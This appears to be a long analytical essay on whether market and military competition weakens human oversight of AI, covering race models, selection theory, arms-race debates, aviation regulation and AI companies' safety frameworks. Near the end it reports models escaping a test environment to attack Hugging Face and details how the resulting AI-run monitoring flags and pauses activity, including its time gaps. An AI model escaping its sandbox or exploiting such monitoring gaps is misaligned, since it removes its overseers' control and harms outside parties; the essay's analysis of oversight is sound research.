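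Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer averages 0.25, because it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages three quarters of the prize, or 0.45 after adjusting for speed and setbacks. Because unsafe developers earn more, unsafe development spreads, even though it makes everyone poorer.

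At this speed, the result depends on the chance of a setback in the following way:

- Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads by itself, and regulation is unnecessary.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads although everyone would do better being safe, so regulation helps.
- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off on average, so regulation would do harm.

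With more developers in the race, the middle range gets wider.

I would not use the 33 per cent figure to set policy. Han and colleagues measured welfare by what developers earn, and the worst that can happen to a developer in their model is to lose those earnings. They got the same thresholds for short races when the setback also hit rivals, but that still leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a developer. If a setback could kill bystanders, few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of one in exchange for faster innovation.

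In long races, safe developers do well at the same 60 per cent risk that favoured unsafe ones in the short race. In one set of figures, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers care about the steady income from the market, which they lose in any round when someone discovers that they have been unsafe. When setbacks are unlikely, competition can even make developers more careful than is good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest monitoring them less in that case.

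They had "businesses, nations and regions" in mind, and both companies and states can be in short or long races. A company that sells AI by subscription is in a long race because it has a steady income to protect, but one that expects the first superintelligence to capture the whole market is in a short race. A state seeking a decisive weapon has no such income and is also in a short race, while two armies that have faced each other for decades are in a long one.

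#### People and language models as players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a two-player version for money. They set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

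A further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, and that those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. That fits the idea that fear of a rival drives people to cut corners. But it doesn't show that more competition makes people less safe, because every player had exactly one rival and the same rules.

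*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, but the players were language models. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the races grew from three players to five, and the pattern depended on which model was playing. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

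### Why companies might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether competition makes AI less safe. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In the model, when there are more firms, each one spends more of its resources on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

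When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, five firms have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, but there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe instead, in which case every firm loses 30. A firm that races expects to gain 10 from the prize and lose 15 from the catastrophe, a net loss of 5. If it drops out and the others carry on as before, it expects to lose 15, so it stays in.

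If the firm responsible for the catastrophe instead had to bear the whole loss of 150, a firm that raced would still expect to lose 5, but it could now avoid that loss by leaving. Firms therefore keep racing because they share the harm, and the same amount of harm would deter them if it fell only on whoever caused it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further in a model of a geopolitical race, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision and leaves only the fear of coming second. But it cancels completely only if a player's choice doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. In the example with five firms, a firm would drop out if doing so cut that chance from 50 per cent to less than about 17 per cent. With only two serious competitors, one dropping out could well have an effect that large.

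Whether competitors share the harm from an accident therefore depends more on the kind of accident than on whether they are companies or states. A faulty loan system mostly hurts the bank and its customers, while an AI that escaped everyone's control would hurt all the competitors, whether a company or an army had built it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on firms' resources as well as on competition. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the chance of catastrophe, because they can put more into both safety and speed, but when there are many, it increases the danger.

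#### The prize and the shared danger

The economist Li Gan tried to measure how much each cause contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan modelled the period between AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning and AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. In the model, laboratories can slow down to give safety research time to catch up, but the first to finish has a better chance of a commercial prize.

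A laboratory accepts another month of delay if that reduces the danger enough. When three laboratories follow a common rule, a month has to reduce the total danger by only 0.25 per cent to make up for getting their profits later. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 per cent. The chance of beating the others to the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the requirement to about 8.3 per cent.

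| | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two laboratories racing** | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| **Three racing** | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Four or five racing** | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| **Three, with no prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **A common rule for all** | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize to whatever would make three laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The figures in the table are therefore not forecasts, and they don't establish whether competition is really that strong. They do show that if laboratories are racing that fast despite that much danger, impatience and shared harm can't be the whole explanation.

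The prize also matters less than it appears to from the table. Gan calculated that if each laboratory had to take all the danger from its own research into account, the risk would fall to 33 per cent even with the prize in place. The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other.

If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. Publishing everything would have a much larger effect. If every laboratory shared its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan found that all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real laboratories would withhold some discoveries, and states would presumably withhold more.

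### What rivals can see

Knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but knowing whether they have slowed down can make it safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research.

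If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without an agreement or regulator forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can compete safely here because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and speed up too.

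The danger has to be considerable before both firms prefer to slow down, though. Suppose their profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Slowing to that speed lowers growth by 10 points a year, so they both prefer it only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. They would accept a 9 per cent risk, because Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms care only about their own lost profits.

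Fudenberg and Koh suggested that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, states could gain more than companies by slowing down together. Two companies that both improve their products can both earn more, but two armies that improve equally gain no advantage over each other. The armies would therefore lose little by slowing down together, so even a small risk from moving faster could make it worthwhile. But slowing down together would be difficult because each army would also gain a great deal by getting ahead alone.

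That temptation grows with secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for the two to keep to a safe pace. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a predictable point. If the news travels slowly enough, or if each is too suspicious that the other will race whatever happens, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain.

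At middling levels of trust, faster news can at first make an early end to the race less likely, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applied similar reasoning to a pause agreed between two countries competing for strategic control instead of commercial leadership. With the payoffs Gan chose, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2, or 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

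The time available to discover a secret programme shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computer chips and a programme that began later would catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than 6 if it began two years later. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth to either side. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement.

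Secrecy is the best reason in any of these models to expect military races to be worse than commercial ones. Companies have secrets too, but they eventually have to show customers their products, while an army may hide its best systems until it uses them. This argument depends on armies being harder to observe than companies, which none of the models tests.

### When competition leaves safety alone

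In all of these models, caution makes AI safer, but Gan pointed out that this needn't be true. If waiting taught people nothing about safety, slowing down would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories in Gan's model. Competition would then do no harm by making them hurry. But if there is useful safety research to do, the time a race takes away from it matters.

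The models mostly leave out Cowen's customers as well. Han and colleagues came closest to including them, since people in their model stop using a product once they discover that its developer has been unsafe. That makes little difference in a short race but helps safe developers in a long one.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can easily include customers. Suppose they prefer safe AI enough that a careful team recovers half the ground it loses by taking precautions, perhaps because they pay it more or give it useful data. Cutting safety then gains a team only half as much ground, and the safety level at which teams stop cutting doubles to 2µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ still at 1, the risk falls from 60 to 20 per cent for five companies with enmity of 0.5, and from 50 per cent to zero for two companies with enmity of 1.

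Two states would get the same benefit only if somebody rewarded them for being careful. An enemy won't, but a state's own commanders might if precautions also made its weapons more reliable. In the earlier comparison, two states with enmity of 1 were in less danger than five companies with enmity of 0.5. If customers reward the companies for safety and nobody rewards the states, the states are in more danger, at 50 per cent compared with 20 per cent for the companies.

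## Do markets and wars select in the same way?

Companies have several things that armies lack, including customers. The table compares the two on seven properties that could influence how rivalry affects oversight. It describes typical cases, and every row has exceptions.

| | Companies in a market | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **How often rivalry tests performance** | Daily, through sales | Rarely, through wars |
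| **What failure costs** | Lost business, sometimes bankruptcy | Lives and influence, sometimes independence |
| **What happens to losers** | Other firms take over their customers | Most states survive and rebuild their armies |
| **What rivals can see and copy** | Products on sale, and often the methods behind them | Little until a war starts, and copying may mean reorganising an army |
| **Authority above the competitors** | Regulators and courts | None that can compel a powerful state |
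| **Who bears the harm** | Customers, staff and people nearby | Soldiers on both sides, and civilians |
| **Time for a person to decide** | Usually hours or more, but milliseconds in automated trading | Usually hours or more, but seconds in missile defence |

### Firms that succeed without knowing why

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can select among firms even if no manager has any foresight. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations, soon the only people still driving are on that road. If the petrol is moved to a different road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver has changed course. In Alchian's theory, profit is like the petrol. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and firms that make losses disappear.

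Alchian therefore distrusted surveys of managers. Suppose wages rise and every manager truthfully reports cutting no jobs. Firms that already employed fewer people will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will end up with fewer staff. In the same way, human review of AI could decline because the banks that had always done the least of it grew fastest, even if managers at every bank said they had never considered cutting it.

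A firm doesn't have to be perfect to survive, only better than its actual rivals. As Alchian put it, somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. So if every bank pays for review, the expense needn't put any of them out of business, but it could once one bank goes without review.

Luck also affects which companies survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has thrived for decades without checking its AI might likewise just have been lucky. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world was, the more likely profits were to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. This is discouraging for oversight of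 AI, because nobody has much experience with the technology.

But selection among firms may be weaker than the story of the travellers implies. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing ensures that more firms will start up than the market can support. If the market has room for most firms, badly adapted ones can last a long time.

### States that lose and survive

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's argument to Alchian and other economists, although Waltz didn't cite them. In Waltz's account, competition weeds out states whose policies fail, and the other states imitate the ones that succeed. He called this imitation socialisation.

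Neither mechanism requires wise leaders. Waltz told a conference in 2008, "I don't like the word rationality," and John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) emphasises that Waltz expected states to ignore the balance of power quite often and to suffer for it.

Yet states rarely disappear. Tanisha Fazal counted the deaths of states since 1816 for the book *State Death* (2007) and found that conquest eliminated many states before 1945 but hardly any since. Rendall points out that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing as great powers and outlived stronger states. States tend to die many at a time, as in the world wars, and geography may matter more to their survival than policy. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is unlikely that Swiss and Swedish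 diplomats were much better.

War is therefore unlikely to remove careful armies in the way that a market can remove careful firms. A state that lost a war because its officers insisted on checking every target would probably survive and still have an army. It might then drop the checks, but that would be its leaders' decision.

Waltz replied that it is easy for a state to survive but hard to become and remain a great power, and that great powers do the most to shape world politics. Walmart likewise matters more to retailing than a corner shop does. Rendall accepts this reply and develops it by defining a state's fitness as its expected influence, arguing that competition for influence favours states inclined to take risks and expand. Napoleon and Bismarck each made his country the leading power in Europe for a time, though neither made it safer.

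If this is right, the states with the most advanced military AI may also be unusually willing to gamble with it. But Rendall also describes selection within states, which discourages such gambles in democracies. Voters there care about security and can remove leaders who endanger it, and elections happen much more often than great wars. The danger would then be greatest in authoritarian great powers. Rendall calls the argument an analogy, so it is a reason to look for this pattern, not evidence that it exists.

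### Why an army can't run the experiment

A company can often find out within a month whether dropping human review helps its sales. Suppose its website gets 1,000 visitors a day and offers half of them a faster service without human review. If 11 per cent of that half buy, compared with 10 per cent of those offered the reviewed service, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test after about 30,000 visits. Now suppose that unsupervised weapons raise an army's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent. Its analysts would need the results of about 770 wars, half of them fought with such weapons and half without, to have the same chance of detecting the improvement.

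Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armies adapt slowly because they lack the direct feedback that a market gives companies. Armies can learn from exercises and from other countries' wars, but these are imperfect substitutes. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 that nobody really knows what will work until armies fight.

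The Soviet Union tried to get round this problem in the 1980s with a system called VRYAN, which was meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. But the KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they sent in worthless ones. The Soviets also had no surprise American attack to check the estimates against, whereas the developers of a self-driving car can test it on real roads.

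Alchian had explained why this sort of learning fails. People can improve by trial and error only if they can tell whether each trial succeeded and compare it with what else they might have done. When conditions keep changing, they can't make the comparison, and trial and error "becomes survival or death".

In a long war, by contrast, militaries get daily evidence of what works. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives, and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Scharre expects other forces to copy the tactic. During such a war, selection among weapons and methods can be as quick as selection among products, and the market would then be a better guide to what happens in war.

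Frequent feedback doesn't necessarily protect oversight, though. The company's month-long trial would show a small rise in sales, but probably not a fault that causes a disaster once in twenty years. So markets can reward a company for dropping review long before anyone sees the harm. A peacetime army gets little evidence of either the benefit or the harm.

### What rivals can see and copy

When managers don't know what works, they tend to copy whatever successful firms have in common. Alchian saw this as a sensible response to uncertainty, and also a comfortable one, because a manager who breaks with convention and fails has no excuse. So a practice can spread because a successful company has it, even if it didn't contribute to the company's success. If the leading AI company does little testing, its rivals may conclude that testing is a waste of money.

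AI developers copy each other quickly. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for so brief a lead. That argument is good if the leader would only sell more for a few months, but weaker if it could use those months to win a war.

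Armies find it harder to see what they should copy. Scharre told Rodriguez that a general can count an enemy's tanks and ships, but may have to fight to learn whose software for controlling drone swarms is better. Even when a method is known to work, an army may need to change its units, training and careers to use it. Cavalry officers, for example, were unenthusiastic about tanks. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armies adopt an innovation unevenly because it requires money and organisational change, and some can manage neither. Scharre therefore describes the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", won by whoever learns to use AI best.

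Slow adoption gives armies some protection, since a dangerous practice will spread through them more slowly than through companies. But because of secrecy, armies sometimes respond to what they imagine a rival is doing. According to Scharre, Germany became interested in chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased their soldiers' suffering and gave neither much advantage.

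### When nobody can stop the contest

Financial regulators have responded to sudden crashes in share prices with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Because every trader has to stop, nobody loses business to a rival that carries on. No regulator could halt both sides of a war, so states would have to agree on a limit themselves and trust each other to keep to it while fighting.

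Time pressure is less distinctive of war than it seems. Trading programs act within milliseconds, while an army can take decades to choose and build an aircraft. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air-defence systems with an automatic mode for when missiles arrive too quickly for the crew to respond. People still decide when to switch it on, so they oversee the system but not each shot. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre expected this kind of automation to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to one another and commanders can only adjust their general instructions.

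Companies can often leave other people to bear the harm from an unsafe product, whereas an unsafe weapon usually harms an army's own soldiers first. Armies still accept a level of danger that few companies could, though we might expect the risk to their own soldiers to make them more careful. Accidents killed more than 5,000 members of the US armed forces between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in service. Scharre writes that military institutions regard deaths in training and testing as tragic but unavoidable. An army used to such losses may also tolerate an unreliable AI system if it expects the system to be useful.

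### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre says military competition in AI isn't an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth is about 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A budget that grows 5 per cent a year doubles in about fourteen years, while one that grows 25 per cent a year doubles in just over three.

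An estimate for 2020 put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. By the time of the interview with Rodriguez, AI's share was still about 1 per cent. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

This is a good argument against the term "arms race", but it has little bearing on oversight. Spending can be a small share of the budget and still grow quickly. More importantly, an army saves money when it removes a person from a decision, so it could automate every order to fire without spending enough to count as an arms race.

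Scharre accepts that states compete but prefers to call their situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. One danger is a race for speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked what his country would do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre compares such a race to a biological arms race, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains an advantage. This race closely resembles natural selection, except that people decide on each increase in speed.

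The other danger is that armies will cut safety testing to get AI into service before their rivals do. Scharre's main example of inadequate testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people, 19 of them in April 2000. Investigators found that the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the dangerous airflow effect that later caused the April crash.

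Investigators blamed that serious failure of oversight on pressure to keep to the schedule, and the programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over testing. Fear of an enemy was not the immediate cause, and even a monopoly can have deadlines. Scharre may well be right that a frightened army would cut more tests, especially in wartime, but the Osprey case shows only that armies will cut them for much weaker reasons.

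A slow bureaucracy doesn't guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

### Feared selection and actual selection

The stakes are higher in war, but companies compete far more often than armies fight. Careful companies may shrink or fail, which we can call actual selection. An army is more likely to give up a careful practice because its leaders expect to lose if they keep it. We can call this feared selection, and it is the kind of strategic choice that Bostrom described.

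Two theories of international relations differ on this point. Waltz thought that states would often act foolishly and suffer for it. Mearsheimer treats states as rational and expects them to foresee the consequences. Now that conquest is rare, Waltz's mechanism has fewer chances to operate, but Mearsheimer's can operate as long as leaders believe that defeat would be terrible.

Markets can correct a mistaken belief about what competition rewards sooner than war can. Suppose everyone wrongly believes that careful organisations lose. If a bank keeps its reviewers, its rivals can see the next year that it still has its customers. An army that keeps its officers in charge cannot show that this works until it fights, so the false belief can last for decades, and each side may take the other's automation as confirmation of it.

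Scharre made a related point in *Killer Apps* (2019), which argues that talk of an AI arms race misunderstands the risks and creates new ones. Such talk has continued. In January 2026, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", according to the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. Abiri describes politicians and technology companies using fear of a foreign lead to argue against safety rules at home. The fear of being selected against can therefore affect companies through their governments, even if no customer has ever punished a company for being careful.

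But a lack of feedback can preserve caution as well as panic. If no war has shown that human control is a handicap, officers who value it can keep insisting on it. In peacetime, the pressure on an army to reduce human oversight depends heavily on what its leaders believe. It could be much weaker or much stronger than the pressure on companies, and it could change within weeks if a crisis or a rival's new weapon frightened those leaders. The pressure in a market is probably steadier, because it depends less on what anyone believes.

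Like an army, a company racing to build the first superintelligence gets no practice rounds in which to learn whether caution would make it lose, so its managers must also act on what they fear.

### Why commanders want to keep control

Armies have strong reasons of their own not to hand decisions to machines. Commanders need their forces to follow orders, and Scharre considers this desire for control a real check on automation. Senior American officers commonly say that people should stay "in the loop", although official policy doesn't require it. If weapons acted faster than political leaders could decide, the leaders might be unable to limit or end a war.

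Friendly fire is another reason. In 2003 the automated Patriot air-defence system twice attacked friendly forces. An army whose AI misidentifies a friendly aircraft can lose the aircraft and its crew, and other pilots may stop trusting the system.

Armies also dislike unreliable equipment, and often require theirs to be tougher than commercial equivalents, even if that makes it bigger, heavier or harder to use. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives this as a reason to expect robust systems, but adds that existing test methods don't suit machine learning. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, so that the armed forces adopt AI sooner and accept lower safety standards.

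These reasons don't protect every kind of oversight equally. A general who values command authority wants weapons that obey, but may be less keen on junior officers who can question orders. Friendly fire and unreliability are arguments for human control only while people make fewer mistakes than the machine, or make different ones and so can catch the machine's in time. If AI became better than people at telling friend from foe, the same concern for soldiers' lives would favour letting it decide.

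It is hard to argue that war must be worse for oversight than business. A company that drops human review of AI often gets the savings while someone else bears the risk, but a commander who drops it puts his or her own forces at risk and may see the results on the first day of fighting.

### What made flying safe

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about why commercial aviation has become so safe despite competition. Hendrycks credits regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft's design before it enters service, and revises its rules as accidents reveal new dangers. Hendrycks wrote that such rules are "written in blood", and that rules for AI would need to come before the disasters.

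Boudry credits customers with keeping airlines safe. Passengers want above all to arrive alive, so an airline that takes risks can lose its reputation and its business. His example is Pan Am, whose serious security failures were exposed when one of its planes was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988. The legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

Pan Am is an awkward example, because lawyers and courts shape settlements as well as customers. Passengers also have very little evidence of how safe an airline is. If two airlines each operated 1,000 flights a day, and one had a fatal crash every 5 million flights and the other every 10 million, the first would crash about once in 14 years and the second about once in 27. A passenger could fly for decades without learning which was safer. A regulator can investigate every crash and near miss at every airline, and make all airlines fix the faults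 it finds.

So regulation probably explains more of the record, although politicians may support strict rules because passengers are frightened. Comparing passenger flights with cargo flights would help to settle the matter, since cargo flights carry no passengers. Neither writer makes that comparison. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that customers and regulators can both miss a fault.

Boudry's explanation applies only in part to armies. Soldiers can't switch to a safer army, but the army is a customer and could refuse to buy weapons that fail its tests. However, there may be only one supplier, and the army may want the weapon very badly. The Pentagon, for example, kept developing the Osprey after four crashes.

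Regulation carries over better, because a state can regulate its own forces. Scharre credits strict procedures, such as the SUBSAFE programme, for the US Navy's extremely low submarine accident rate. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Rival navies can therefore have very different safety records, and one can be careful without an authority above both to compel it.

Doing the same for military AI is difficult for two reasons. First, aviation rules improved over millions of flights, and submarines go to sea in peacetime, but a system built for a major war may have no such record. Second, an aviation regulator binds every airline in its market, so none of them loses customers by complying, but a navy's rules bind only that navy. This didn't matter much for SUBSAFE, because preventing accidental sinkings left the Americans better off whatever the Soviets did. Human review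 of an AI's targets would be as easy to defend if it prevented more losses than the delay caused, but armies may not find out whether it does until they are at war.

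## Has competition weakened oversight in companies and armed forces?

If the competitive selection argument is right, oversight in companies and armed forces should have fallen, rivalry should have caused the fall, and the organisations that cut oversight should have gained customers, won battles or been imitated as a result.

The argument depends on all three, because a monopoly may also drop its reviewers to save money, and a company that cuts its checks out of fear of a rival may gain nothing by it.

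Even the fall in oversight is hard to measure. Suppose a company's staff check 1,000 of the 10,000 actions its AI agents take in one year, and 3,000 of the 300,000 they take in the next. The company can truthfully say it tripled its checks, although the share of actions checked fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Companies usually announce new safeguards but seldom publish the share of actions they check.

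### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Both go beyond what the law requires, so they indicate how much restraint a company will promise while it competes with rivals.

Before it changed its rules in 2025, OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

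The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

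OpenAI's clause lets the least careful company set the standard for the others, though it doesn't start a race to zero. Suppose three companies' safeguards scored 90, 80 and 50 out of 100. If the two more careful companies both had the clause, each could drop to 51, but neither could go lower unless the third company did.

The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the world is already dangerous, so it offers less protection than it seems to. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, a release that adds half a percentage point multiplies it by six. If the chance is already 10 per cent, the same release raises it by only a twentieth, which a company might not call meaningful. Ten companies that reasoned this way would together add about five percentage points.

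A clause that allows a company to lower its safeguards doesn't show that the company has lowered them. OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause in its account of how it handled Astra, the first model it judged might be Critical.

Anthropic went further by replacing a safety commitment in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) said the new version of the policy narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model.

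The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its website on 2 December. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. So Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone.

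Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when a company will most need such a promise, according to the competitive selection argument. Anthropic says it may also pause in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

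| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **What can justify weaker protection** | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other developers' systems already pose much of the danger |
| **Who decides** | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and an independent trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |
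| **What the company must publish** | That it has lowered its safeguards, and evidence that they are still stronger than the rival's | How its models and protections compare with competitors', and why it is going ahead |

Anthropic's stated reason for its change is close to what Hendrycks predicted, but the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to feared rather than actual selection. This happened in a company, although armies seemed more prone to it.

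The fear may also be exaggerated. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slowed down, its rivals slowed a little too, and the danger fell. If real companies behaved like that, a pause by one company would do some good. Anthropic's argument is stronger if rivals would not slow down, or if the company that paused would lose its influence over safety rules.

The new policy also added some oversight. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outside researchers would need, the company must show a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who comments on it publicly. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's decisions than before, but have less assurance that the company will stop.

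### What companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as major training runs, and did not monitor every use of models with tools.

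This serious gap in oversight may have opened even while OpenAI's monitoring was growing, because its models' abilities grew faster. Such a gap is just as dangerous as one caused by a decline in oversight, but looking for safeguards that a company has removed would not reveal it.

OpenAI responded by slowing down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet more thoroughly, and began to monitor its strongest models' use of tools during all such training and testing.

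In the new monitoring, automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. AI therefore does nearly all of the monitoring, and although people can stop a model that misbehaves, it might continue for up to an hour after the system detects the problem.

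OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If two companies each had 120 units of computing power, one that monitored everything would get 100 units of work done, while a rival that monitored nothing would get 120. The real difference would be smaller, because not all work needs monitoring. Hendrycks expected competition to eliminate this sort of overhead, but OpenAI took it on.

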